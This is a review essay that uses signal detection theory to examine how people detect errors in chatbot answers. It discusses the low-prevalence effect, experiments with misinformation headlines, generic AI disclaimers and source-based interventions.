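Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, whose targets are very rare. Breast cancer incidence in Australia, for example, is about 115 per 100,000.

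Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1 to 30 percent of images contained a target with searches in which 40 to 60 percent did. When targets were rare, c was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), so people were much readier to answer that there was no target. The difference in d′ was only 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. (These are standardised effect sizes, so c itself didn't rise by 1.80.)

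The true change in c may be smaller than estimated. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when weak results from small studies go unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, neither problem is likely to explain an effect this large.

If people treat AI answers the same way, then as a chatbot improves, they will miss a larger share of its errors and reject fewer of its true answers.

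### Needing more evidence or looking less

A leading explanation of the low-prevalence effect, by Wolfe and Van Wert, involves two thresholds. One is how much an object must look like a target before the searcher calls it one. The other is how long she looks before answering that no target is there. When targets are rare, she may demand more evidence, stop sooner, or both.

A searcher who stops sooner misses more targets, but she also sees fewer harmless objects that she could mistake for one. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall, much as they do when she demands more evidence. The same can happen when someone reads a long chatbot answer. Suppose each answer contains ten statements, and a false answer contains one false statement. A reader notices 80 percent of the false statements she reads, wrongly objects to 2 percent of the true ones, and rejects the whole answer if she objects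 to anything in it.

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads all ten statements | 83% | 18% | 1.87 | −0.03 |
| She reads five at random | 46% | 10% | 1.19 | 0.71 |

Her d′ drops by about a third, although she judges each statement she reads as well as before. In the meta-analysis, d′ was only slightly lower when targets were rare, which suggests that people mainly demand more evidence. If shorter searches explained the whole low-prevalence effect, d′ would have fallen noticeably as c rose. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects the shorter-search explanation, for displays that change while people search them.

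Habit may also contribute. People who almost always answer "absent" can start giving that answer too quickly. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which making people wait before responding reduced the change in c.

Practice with planted targets helps, though perhaps only with targets like the planted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They missed fewer targets when the researchers added some displays with a known target and gave feedback after each. When there were two rare targets, T and O, people improved most on the one planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted targets changed which objects people looked at. They didn't change how many objects people inspected or how much evidence they required.

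A company could similarly plant known errors in its chatbot's answers to keep employees alert. On this evidence, employees who practised on invented citations would get better at noticing them, but might still overlook a wrong dose.

### Learning from corrections

The low-prevalence effect is larger when people learn after each image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback added nearly one standard deviation to the change in c. When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that the image had no target, so people come to expect none. Feedback summaries after each block of images had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

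Without feedback, the threshold can even move the other way. Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items that varied gradually from one category to another. As the researchers made one category rarer, people widened it to include items they would earlier have left out. Lyu and colleagues later showed that feedback reversed this. In visual search, leaving out feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect but doesn't reverse it.

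Judging whether an answer is false is more like sorting than searching, at least if the answer is short. A chatbot user who never learns which answers were false might therefore start objecting to smaller and smaller flaws as the chatbot improves.

What a reader learns about the chatbot also depends on which answers she checks. Suppose she rejects 60 percent of false answers and 20 percent of true ones, and 5 of every 100 answers are false. She then rejects 22 of the 100, of which 3 are false and 19 are true. If she checks none of them, she may conclude that the chatbot is wrong 22 percent of the time. If she checks only those 22, she finds 3 errors and may conclude that it is wrong 3 percent of the time, because she accepted the other 2 false answers. She would have to check all 100 answers to learn that the real figure is 5 percent.

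In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18 percent said they had not, and 14 percent were unsure. One unsure participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". More than half of those who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. People who rely on this cue would get no warning from a false answer that was clear and well written, and might come to think the chatbot more reliable than it is.

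### News feeds with more or fewer false headlines

People tend to believe what others tell them. One proposed reason, which Pfänder and Altay mention, is that most of what people tell each other is true. On this view, someone who falls for a rare falsehood may be following a rule that usually works.

In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Orchinik, Martel, Rand and Bhui randomly assigned people to see mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever kind was less common. Those who saw mostly true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true, and the reverse was true for those who saw mostly false headlines. The researchers explain this with a model in which earlier headlines give people an initial leaning about the next one before they have thought about it.

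A change of threshold would produce the same pattern of errors. The leaning also carries over to new surroundings, according to *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (Orchinik, 2024). Participants in a study of AI answers may therefore bring trust built up in everyday use, and their first few judgments may reflect that trust more than the mix of true and false answers in the study.

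Another large study provides less clear evidence. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) ran two experiments in which 2,735 Americans each rated about 18 headlines, of which 17, 33, 50, 66 or 83 percent were false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less, but were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They also became more overconfident in their ability to tell the difference.

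The two published accounts of these experiments differ on whether the threshold changed. The abstract of the 2023 preprint by Altay and colleagues reports that higher shares of false news made people more skeptical, and more likely to rate true news as false. The abstract of the 2024 journal article reports no effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were. Because the two analyses used the same participants and still reached different conclusions, any change was probably small. People can evidently lose trust in a source without judging its individual statements much differently.

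In *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), Lee et al. showed 499 people health and science information as a run of false items, a run of true items, or a balanced mix. After a run of false items, people were more likely to judge later items false, and their judgments were more accurate. The researchers interpret this as useful vigilance. But a greater readiness to answer "false" would also explain the higher accuracy if enough of the later items were false.

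In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd studied 122 children aged four to seven. The more false statements the children had heard, the more evidence they gathered before judging a claim on a new subject, and this made them better at catching misinformation. The children could recognise the earlier statements as false. A chatbot's subtle errors may not have this effect, because users who don't notice an error have no reason to become more careful.

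### Telling people how much is true

*Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) reports rejection rates for true and false items separately, so readers can calculate d′ and c. In three experiments, 170, 208 and 240 German speakers judged 72 trivia statements. The researchers told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false, and showed the stated percentage above every statement. The actual shares of true statements were two thirds and one third, respectively.

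In the first experiment, participants earned nothing extra for correct judgments. In the second, they earned a small bonus for each correct judgment and saw their score after every 12 statements. The third experiment offered a larger bonus. The table covers statements that were new to participants and that people in an earlier study had judged with accuracy little better than chance. d′ and c are calculated from the average rates.

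| Experiment | Stated share of true statements | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 68% | 58% | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 70% | 63% | 52% | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 30% | 61% | 48% | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | 37% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 63% | 52% | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 75% | 48% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Participants who expected mostly false statements rejected more statements, both true and false, and d′ stayed almost the same. The difference in c was small in the first experiment and at least twice as large in the other two. Knowing the error rate seems to have influenced participants less than knowing it and having a reason to use it.

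Even with a bonus, people adjusted too little. In the second and third experiments, those who expected mostly false statements got about 58 percent of these hard statements right, when answering "false" every time would have got them 67 percent.

Expectations also changed the effect of repetition, which makes statements seem truer. Participants had earlier rated how interesting some of the statements were. In the second and third experiments, having seen a hard statement before raised acceptance by about 5 percentage points among people who expected mostly false statements, but by 11 or 12 points among people who expected mostly true ones.

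Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, found a similar difference with news headlines. Their 4,966 participants first saw 16 headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true, and later rated how much they believed 18 headlines. Repetition raised belief less among participants who had first seen mostly false headlines. The researchers argue that this is reasonable, since repetition supports a claim only if its source usually tells the truth.

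Repetition can affect d′ as well as the threshold. For easy statements that participants in the second experiment had seen before, d′ was about 1.68 when they expected mostly false statements and 1.42 when they expected mostly true ones. For new easy statements, the figures were closer, at 1.65 and 1.57. People who trusted the source seem to have let familiarity override some of what they knew. Users who trust a chatbot could be misled in the same way if it repeats a mistake several times in one conversation.

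### Studies of AI advice

The experiments above used headlines, health and science information, and trivia, so applying their results to chatbots is an extrapolation. Some of the experiments on AI errors in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested ways to help people deal with the errors. One gave people incorrect suggestions along with prompts that made them think first, and another told some people in which situations the system tended to fail. These experiments show whether the prompts or the description helped, but not whether people would have behaved differently with a system that failed less often.

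*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) comes closer to the question. One of its experiments changes the quality of AI advice partway through and follows people's decisions in one period before the change and two after it. This design can show how quickly people adjust. In two other experiments, the share of correct decisions fell when the AI system was wrong, from 51 to 34 percent in an art task with non-experts and from 51 to 44 percent in a task for dermatology professionals.

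The professionals also made less use of good advice. When the advice was right, they corrected an average of 10 percent of their own mistakes, compared with 31 percent in the art task. Both the tasks and the people differed, so expertise may not be the reason. But if the professionals were more inclined to reject advice, that would explain why it both harmed and helped them less.

The same trade-off appeared among individuals in the art task, where the AI system was wrong in 5 of 24 cases. People who did better on those 5 tended to do worse on the other 19, with a correlation of −0.42. If a researcher had looked only at the 5 wrong cases, many of the people who seemed to be the best judges would have been those who gained least from the system when it was right.

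In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, a quarter of the advice was wrong. Participants overrode 30.5 percent of all recommendations, and about a third of those they overrode were wrong. That share would be smaller with a more accurate system if people kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, but the results for trivia and visual search suggest that both rates would fall. People would probably override less often, rejecting a smaller share of the good advice but also missing a larger share of the bad.

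### Laboratory mixes and deployed chatbots

The share of AI answers that are false varies widely between experiments, and also between the subjects people ask chatbots about. The last three rows of this table give the results of the chatbot tests described in the previous section.

| Setting | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Film details, Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all |
| General knowledge, both studies by Nahar and colleagues | 67% |
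| Questions with conflicting sources, Yazan and colleagues | 50% |
| Used-car prices, Mishra and colleagues | 25% |
| Art task, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* | 21% |
| Voters' questions on the 2026 US elections, Innovating for the Public Good | 5.1% |
| Questions on the same elections, Forum AI | Nearly 40% |
| Financial questions, Saturn | 57% |

None of the last three figures is an error rate for chatbots in general. The tests covered subjects where mistakes have serious consequences, pooled results from more than one chatbot, and counted errors in different ways. A user who asks mainly about recipes or spelling may see far fewer errors than any of these figures suggest.

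An experiment in which two thirds of the answers are false may resemble asking a chatbot for tax advice more than asking it everyday questions. Participants who notice how many answers are false will probably become more suspicious than they are at home. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate will then both be higher than in daily use. Schmidt and Heck's third experiment gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. People rejected 63 percent of hard false statements when they expected most statements to be false, and 48 percent when they expected most to be true.

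That difference came from telling people the mix of true and false answers and paying them for correct judgments. People who have to work out the mix themselves may adjust much less, especially if they can't tell which answers are false. In that case, a laboratory study's hit rate may estimate everyday detection better than the difference in error rates would suggest.

### What survives a change of mix

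Of the usual measures, d′ is the most likely to carry over from an experiment to daily use. It hardly changed in the average visual search experiment, and it changed little for hard trivia statements, though the hit rate moved by up to 15 percentage points.

d′ can still fall if people pay less attention. Participants in a detection study know that their task is to judge answers, and they usually read each one through. A person at work who has had 50 good answers in a row may skim the next, and her d′ will drop for the same reason it did for the reader who looked at only half of the statements. Visual search experiments may understate this danger, because their participants also have nothing to do but search.

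Errors may also be harder to spot when they are rare, because developers who reduce a model's error rate may remove the obvious errors first. If the remaining errors are mostly subtle, like the fabrications that people most often missed in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, d′ will be lower with the better model, even if people read just as carefully.

The effect of an intervention may also depend on the mix of true and false content. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) reports that a nudge, a light prompt that doesn't restrict people's choices, made people more selective about what they shared when misinformation was a smaller part of what they saw. The study measured sharing, so people's beliefs may not have changed. But a warning tested only on mostly false AI answers could likewise have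 a different effect when most answers are true.

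## Why a general warning can lower belief in true answers

Chatbots commonly come with a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is the same whether the answer above it is true or false. Hoes and colleagues found that common interventions against false news also made people doubt true news, and signal detection theory gives a reason to expect the same from chatbot warnings:

1. A general warning contains no information about which answers are false.
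2. If a reader's evidence about each answer doesn't change, neither does her sensitivity.
3. If her sensitivity doesn't change, she can reject more false answers only by lowering her threshold, which means rejecting more true answers too.

If a general warning makes people reject more false answers without changing their evidence, it will therefore make them reject more true ones too. But a warning may change their evidence by leading them to read more closely or look something up.

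### A warning as news about the error rate

Suppose a warning changes only a reader's estimate of how often the chatbot errs, raising it from 5 percent of answers to 15 percent. By Bayes' rule, the odds she gives of an answer being false rise by a factor of about 3.4 for every answer, including the true ones.

| Her estimate of the chance that an answer is false | After the warning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
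| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 77% |

The answers keep their order, from least to most suspicious, so the area under her ROC curve stays the same. If she rejects any answer she thinks is more than 40 percent likely to be false, she will now reject the ones she had thought were 20 percent likely to be false. If her first estimates were right, four in five of those are true. Her belief in the true answers she still accepts also falls.

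Her belief falls most for answers she already doubted. It falls by 26 points for an answer she gave a 20 percent chance of being false, but by only 2 points for one she gave a 1 percent chance. False answers seem doubtful more often than true ones, so her average belief will usually fall further for false answers. The gap between the two averages then widens, although she has learned nothing about any single answer. A wider gap in average ratings is therefore weak evidence that a warning improved detection.

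### Warnings that hint at particular answers

Few general warnings help people pick out false answers, but some come close. In September 2023, ChatGPT's notice mentioned inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts". If a chatbot made most of its errors about people and places, that wording could raise readers' sensitivity by directing their doubt to those answers. But nearly every factual answer contains a person, a place or a fact, so the wording excludes very few answers.

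A warning can also remind a reader of something she knows, for example that chatbots invent court cases. She may then doubt a legal citation more than a recipe. Her sensitivity would rise, but only because she already had the relevant knowledge.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that survey respondents were largely aware that chatbots make mistakes, and that they consistently gave low marks to phrases like "AI can make mistakes". Readers who already know this learn nothing new about the error rate from such a notice, so it may not change their threshold for accepting an answer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, suggests that users who see the same warning repeatedly may stop noticing it, or may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more. In the second case, the warning would make them accept more false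 answers.

In Blanchard and colleagues' review, medical students' use of ChatGPT's advice didn't detectably change after the standard notice, which fits the idea that many people ignore it. If nobody heeds a warning, it won't lower belief in true answers or help people spot false ones.

### Reading more closely

When a warning has an effect, it may work by making people read more carefully. A reader who slows down may notice that two sentences contradict each other, or remember a fact that doesn't fit. Her d′ can then rise even though the warning didn't point to any particular answer.

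If a warning persuaded the reader in the previous section to read all ten of an answer's statements instead of five, her d′ would rise, but she would also reject more true answers, because each extra statement is another chance for her to object by mistake. So a rise in rejected true answers doesn't prove that a warning produced only blanket skepticism.

Closer reading also helps only if the answer contains some sign that it is wrong, or if the reader knows enough to spot the error. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for an obscure treaty, a person who has never heard of the treaty can reread the sentence several times without detecting the mistake.

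### A warning that seemed to work

The main evidence against the argument comes from a 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Each of the 419 participants judged six true and twelve false answers written by GPT-3.5. 212 of them saw a warning beside every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's notice about people, places and facts. The other 207 saw the same answers without the warning.

The table gives the average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5, and the share of answers that participants rejected with a rating of 1 or 2.

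| | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Rejected, no warning | Rejected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Gross fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The main results imply that people rejected at most 28 percent of true answers. An appendix that lists the share of "unsure" ratings shows that the actual rate was far lower.

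Warned participants rated both kinds of fabrication significantly lower and clicked "dislike" on them more often, but did neither for true answers. Nahar and colleagues conclude that the warning improved detection and that their result eases the worry about blind skepticism.

The effect was small. The interaction, which measures how much the warning's effect differed between the three kinds of answer, had a partial eta squared of 0.01. This is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings that the interaction accounts for. The figure for the kind of answer itself was 0.59. Participants' ratings depended very largely on what the answer said, and the warning changed the strength of that relationship only slightly.

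A change in expectations can widen the gap in average ratings, so rejection rates are a better test. Across both kinds of fabrication, participants rejected 36.8 percent of false answers without the warning and 44.6 percent with it. Combined with the rejection rates for true answers, these figures imply that d′ rose from about 1.03 to 1.27. The gain was similar for subtle fabrications (0.70 to 0.93) and gross ones (1.32 to 1.59).

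The share of true answers that people rejected fell slightly with the warning, from 8.6 percent. If the warning had only moved people's thresholds, a shift large enough to explain the extra rejections of false answers would have raised that share to about 12 percent, or higher if impressions of false answers vary more than impressions of true ones.

The criterion c also fell, from about 0.85 to 0.77. A fall in c can reflect a small loss of trust, but it can also result from a change in d′, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when d′ changes. Measured from the centre of the true-answer curve, the threshold was at 1.36 standard deviations without the warning and 1.40 with it. The simplest reading is that the false answers came to seem more false while the threshold stayed about the same, as one would expect if people read more carefully.

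However, the gain in d′ is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.40 if every judgment were independent, but the true interval is wider because each person judged 18 answers. The gain also depends on the cutoff. If "unsure" counts as rejection, the gain shrinks to 0.11 and its interval includes zero.

### Why "no significant change" is not "no harm"

The test for a change in the ratings of true answers gave a p value of .67, so the data are compatible with no change. They are also compatible with some changes, because the result implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.08 points to a rise of about 0.12. A fall of 0.08 would be half the size of the effect on subtle fabrications.

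Such a fall would matter most where errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and the warning affects users as it did in the experiment. They would reject about 4 more of the false answers. The best estimate is that they would reject slightly fewer true answers, but even if every judgment is treated as independent, the data are also consistent with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points, or 15 more true answers rejected.

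An experiment with twelve false answers and six true ones measures a warning's effect on belief more precisely for the false answers, although the effect on true answers may matter more outside the laboratory. To show that a warning does no appreciable harm, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance.

### Conditions that favoured the warning

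Careful reading was more likely to help in the experiment than in ordinary use. Participants rated the accuracy of every answer, so even those without the warning had a reason to think about whether it was true. They spent about 13 minutes on 18 answers, or about 43 seconds on each. Comparing how long people spent on each answer with and without the warning would directly test whether the warning made them read more carefully.

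The fabrications were also unusual because Nahar and colleagues told the model that it could win a game by producing hallucinated content, and asked for subtle or noticeable fabrications. For a question about Napoleon's height, the noticeable version made him 7 feet 2 inches tall. When participants explained why they had judged answers to be hallucinated, 71 percent mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58 percent logical errors and 58 percent a lack of common sense. A close reader can find logical errors without knowing the subject, but errors that a model makes unprompted may be harder to detect this way.

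Nahar and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were mostly educated and used to technology, may have been better than the general public at telling truth from falsehood. They point out that more motivation doesn't help people who lack the ability or knowledge to use it.

Both groups may also have received a warning. According to the paper's ethics statement, participants knew that a machine had written the texts and that some might contain hallucinations. If both groups learned this before they started, the experiment compared a reminder on every answer with a single notice at the beginning.

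Even under these conditions, the warning had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared the answers. People may share something for reasons other than believing it.

### A video about what AI can fake

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found the pattern that the argument predicts, though with news items rather than chatbot answers. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another saw how the same tools could make art (a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes). The third saw no video.

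All participants then saw eight news items, each a headline with an image, and said whether each event had ever occurred. Four items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

People who had seen the disinformation video answered "no" more often than those who had seen no video. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times as high, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The increase didn't differ detectably between true and false items. Many viewers of this video said it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video had a smaller effect that was not significant.

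| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | −0.22 |

Sensitivity hardly differed, while c moved towards rejection. (The paper also gives a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, but this lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38 and is probably a misprint.)

The evidence for a change of threshold is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. A direct comparison of c across the three groups was not significant (p = .117). The analysis of individual judgments did give a significant result, but it treated the judgments as independent even though each person made eight, which makes p values too small. The results for d′ are also imprecise. Based on the intervals for the two groups, the disinformation video could have changed d′ by anything from about −0.2 to 0.2.

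The items may have been too hard for extra care to help. Participants were barely better than chance (d′ of about 0.15 overall), and the video gave no tips on what to look for. Someone who looks twice at a convincing picture of an unfamiliar event still doesn't know whether it happened. By contrast, participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues could already tell many fabrications from true answers, so a warning could prompt them to use that ability.

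In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested warnings and similar interventions on language models acting as readers. Most of the interventions shifted the models' response bias more than their sensitivity, though a plain forewarning did improve one model's sensitivity.

### Being told to distrust an AI system

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked people directly to be skeptical. In four experiments, 131 participants sorted 216 images on their own and then again with advice from a supposed AI system. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out. Others decided whether pictures of faces, objects and scenes were real or AI-generated.

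The advice was right about 90 percent of the time at first, then fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 percent before returning to 90. One group heard that the system performed well, that it might make some errors and that they should use its advice. The distrust group heard the same information in a different order. They also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to the system's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

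Advice helped both groups, but it helped the skeptical group slightly less, raising their d′ by 0.85, compared with 0.89 in the neutral group. This d′ measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they told right advice from wrong. How often people accepted the advice is more direct evidence of that.

| | Neutral instruction | Distrust instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 54.0% | 55.8% |
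| Right advice rejected | 14.1% | 14.9% |

These rates imply a d′ for the advice of 1.17 in the neutral group and 1.19 in the distrust group, and a c of 0.49 and 0.45. Both differences are tiny. Part of this d′ comes from people's own ability to sort the images. A statistical comparison of how often the two groups accepted advice overall also favoured no difference, by about 14 to 1.

A more detailed analysis suggested that the distrust instruction was slightly harmful. Correct advice improved the skeptical group's sorting less than the neutral group's, and the 95 percent interval for this difference excluded zero. The skeptical group's sorting suffered slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could be chance. Results favoured the distrust instruction in only one of the four experiments.

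According to a summary by TRR 318, the Paderborn University research centre where Peters and Scharlau worked on the project, Peters said that the instruction "had hardly any impact on the use of advice". That is a fairer description than saying that the instruction made people worse. The experiments therefore show that asking people to review each piece of advice critically doesn't ensure that they do it better, but they don't show what happens when a warning makes people much more suspicious.

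Differences between individuals fit the threshold account more clearly. People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but gained less from right advice. Yazan and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiment with chatbot answers. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a particular person more distrustful would produce the same trade-off.

Peters and Scharlau also describe mixed results for chatbot disclaimers. In a study by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer shown before the conversation didn't change people's attitudes to the chatbot's output. Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance among learners using a language model. Peters and Scharlau suspect that a permanent warning works better than an initial one.

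### When the evidence is on the screen

A single warning at the start can work if people have good evidence of their own. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to play doctors and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled all 60 pictures and got 10 wrong.

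In the second of three experiments, about half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems are fallible, can be biased and can make mistaken recommendations. The others read only that such systems can help reduce human error.

The AI system gave wrong advice only on pictures in which 60 percent of the cells were dark. Warned participants followed its advice on 17 percent of these pictures, and unwarned participants on about 30 percent. Pictures with 40 percent dark cells were about as hard to judge, but the advice on them was right, and both groups went against it about 6 percent of the time. For these two kinds of picture, the averages imply a d′ of about 2.5 with the warning and 2.1 without it.

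The benefit lasted after the AI system was switched off. People who hadn't read the warning still made the system's characteristic mistake on 27 or 28 percent of such pictures, compared with 13 or 14 percent for those who had. Warned participants were also more likely to report noticing errors in the advice: 93 percent did, compared with 82 percent of the others. They seem to have looked at the cells instead of relying on the label.

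A third experiment, with 243 people, gave less encouraging results. While the AI system was on, participants got 32 percent of the misleading pictures wrong with the warning and 35 percent without it. People who worked without AI advice made fewer errors than either group.

These results count against the idea that a general warning can only shift the threshold. They also show how much a warning's effect depends on the task. Someone who completely distrusted the AI system and compared the colours herself would still have done very well. The distrust instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiments may have done so little because many participants found the images hard to sort, so if they ignored the advice they had only a weak judgment of their own to rely on. Their neutral group had also been told that the system made errors, which made a large difference between the groups less likely.

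An earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, with 175 students, separates the effect of attention from that of knowing the error rate. Students who were told that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong followed the misleading advice 13 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for students who were told nothing about accuracy. Yet the uninformed students later estimated the system's error rate more accurately. They guessed 22 percent and the informed students guessed 27 percent, when the true rate was about 17 percent. The uninformed students knew roughly how unreliable the system was but still sometimes followed its wrong advice.

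A third group heard the same information in a more favourable form, that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct. They followed the misleading advice 20 percent of the time. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error rather than accuracy, but the difference between these two wordings was not significant.

### Warnings that ask people to check

A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose sees nothing like the coloured cells. If she doesn't know the answer and the text has no visible flaw, a warning can improve her judgment only if it leads her to check another source.

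Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* preferred wording that advises readers to check, such as "double-check for accuracy" or "verify results". This advice is as general as "AI can make mistakes", since it applies equally to every answer. But a reader who follows it gets new evidence about the specific answer she is reading, which can make her better at telling true answers from false ones.

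The survey measured whether people liked the advice, not whether they followed it. The browser records in Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggest that following it may not be enough either, because more visits to ordinary websites didn't make people's choices more accurate. Whether a request to check protects belief in true answers depends on what the reader finds. A source that confirms a true answer restores her confidence in it, but a misleading source may lead her to reject it.

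## Help that bears on the particular answer

A general warning raises the reader's odds that an answer is false by the same factor for every answer, while clues about individual answers can raise those odds for some and lower them for others. If the clues mostly raise the odds for false answers, the reader gets better at telling true answers from false ones.

Suppose a chatbot cites a web page under each answer. The pages contradict half of the false answers and, because some pages are wrong or out of date, a tenth of the true ones. A false answer is therefore five times as likely to be contradicted as a true one. A reader who had given an answer a 20 percent chance of being false should raise that to 56 percent if the page contradicts the answer, and lower it to 12 percent if it doesn't.

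The reader in earlier sections rejected 60 percent of false answers and 20 percent of true ones, which gives a d′ of 1.10. If she also rejects every answer that its page contradicts, she will reject 80 percent of false answers and 28 percent of true ones, and her d′ will rise to 1.42. This assumes that the pages also contradict some answers she didn't already doubt. If she had only lowered her threshold for rejecting answers until she rejected 28 percent of true ones, she would have rejected 70 percent of false ones.

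A clue can help a reader tell true answers from false ones only if it appears more often with false answers than with true ones and she notices it. If every answer has a citation and she never opens any, the citations don't help her judge which answers are true. She may still take them as a sign of care and accept more answers, both true and false.

### Search results

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar and colleagues asked 560 participants to each rate the accuracy of nine answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to search for themselves, starting from a query the researchers had already typed in, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

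The table gives the average accuracy ratings, from 1 to 5. The last column is the rating of true answers minus the average rating of the two kinds of false answer.

| | True answers | Subtle fabrications | Gross fabrications | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.65 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.98 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 1.14 |

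Giving people results lowered their belief in false answers and left their belief in true ones about the same. Based on the published averages and spreads, ratings of true answers could have fallen by at most about 0.12 points, while ratings of false answers fell by roughly 0.3. People who searched for themselves also believed the true answers slightly more than each of the other groups did, and these differences were statistically significant.

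A change of threshold alone can't easily explain ratings that move in opposite directions, but people choosing more extreme ratings could. People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings, at 4.32 out of 5 for true answers compared with 3.91 in the group without results. Some of the increase in the gap from 0.65 to 1.14 may therefore reflect more extreme ratings. Nahar and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could check this by drawing ROC curves from the ratings.

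About 91 percent of the results contained a correct answer, whether they were supplied or people found them, so the quality of the evidence doesn't explain why only people's own searches raised belief in true answers. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence from an AI system when it confirms the system's own answer, but accept it when it counts against that answer. They call for a replication, which seems right because the difference was only 0.17 points.

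Searching helped participants in Nahar and colleagues' study, but visiting ordinary websites did not help those in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where sources conflicted. The quality of the search results may explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues had picked neutral questions and left out obscure ones, and a search usually answered the questions they kept.

Search results made people like the model less. They rated it 3.55 out of 5 overall without results and about 3.3 with them. The lower rating was fair, since two thirds of the answers were false, but a company that adds search results to its chatbot may improve its users' judgment and lose some of their goodwill.

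### Sources and explanations

Commercial chatbots more often offer a few links and a paragraph of explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants each answer eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

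The rejection rates below come from how often participants' final answers differed from Theta's. d′ and c are calculations from those rates.

| | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
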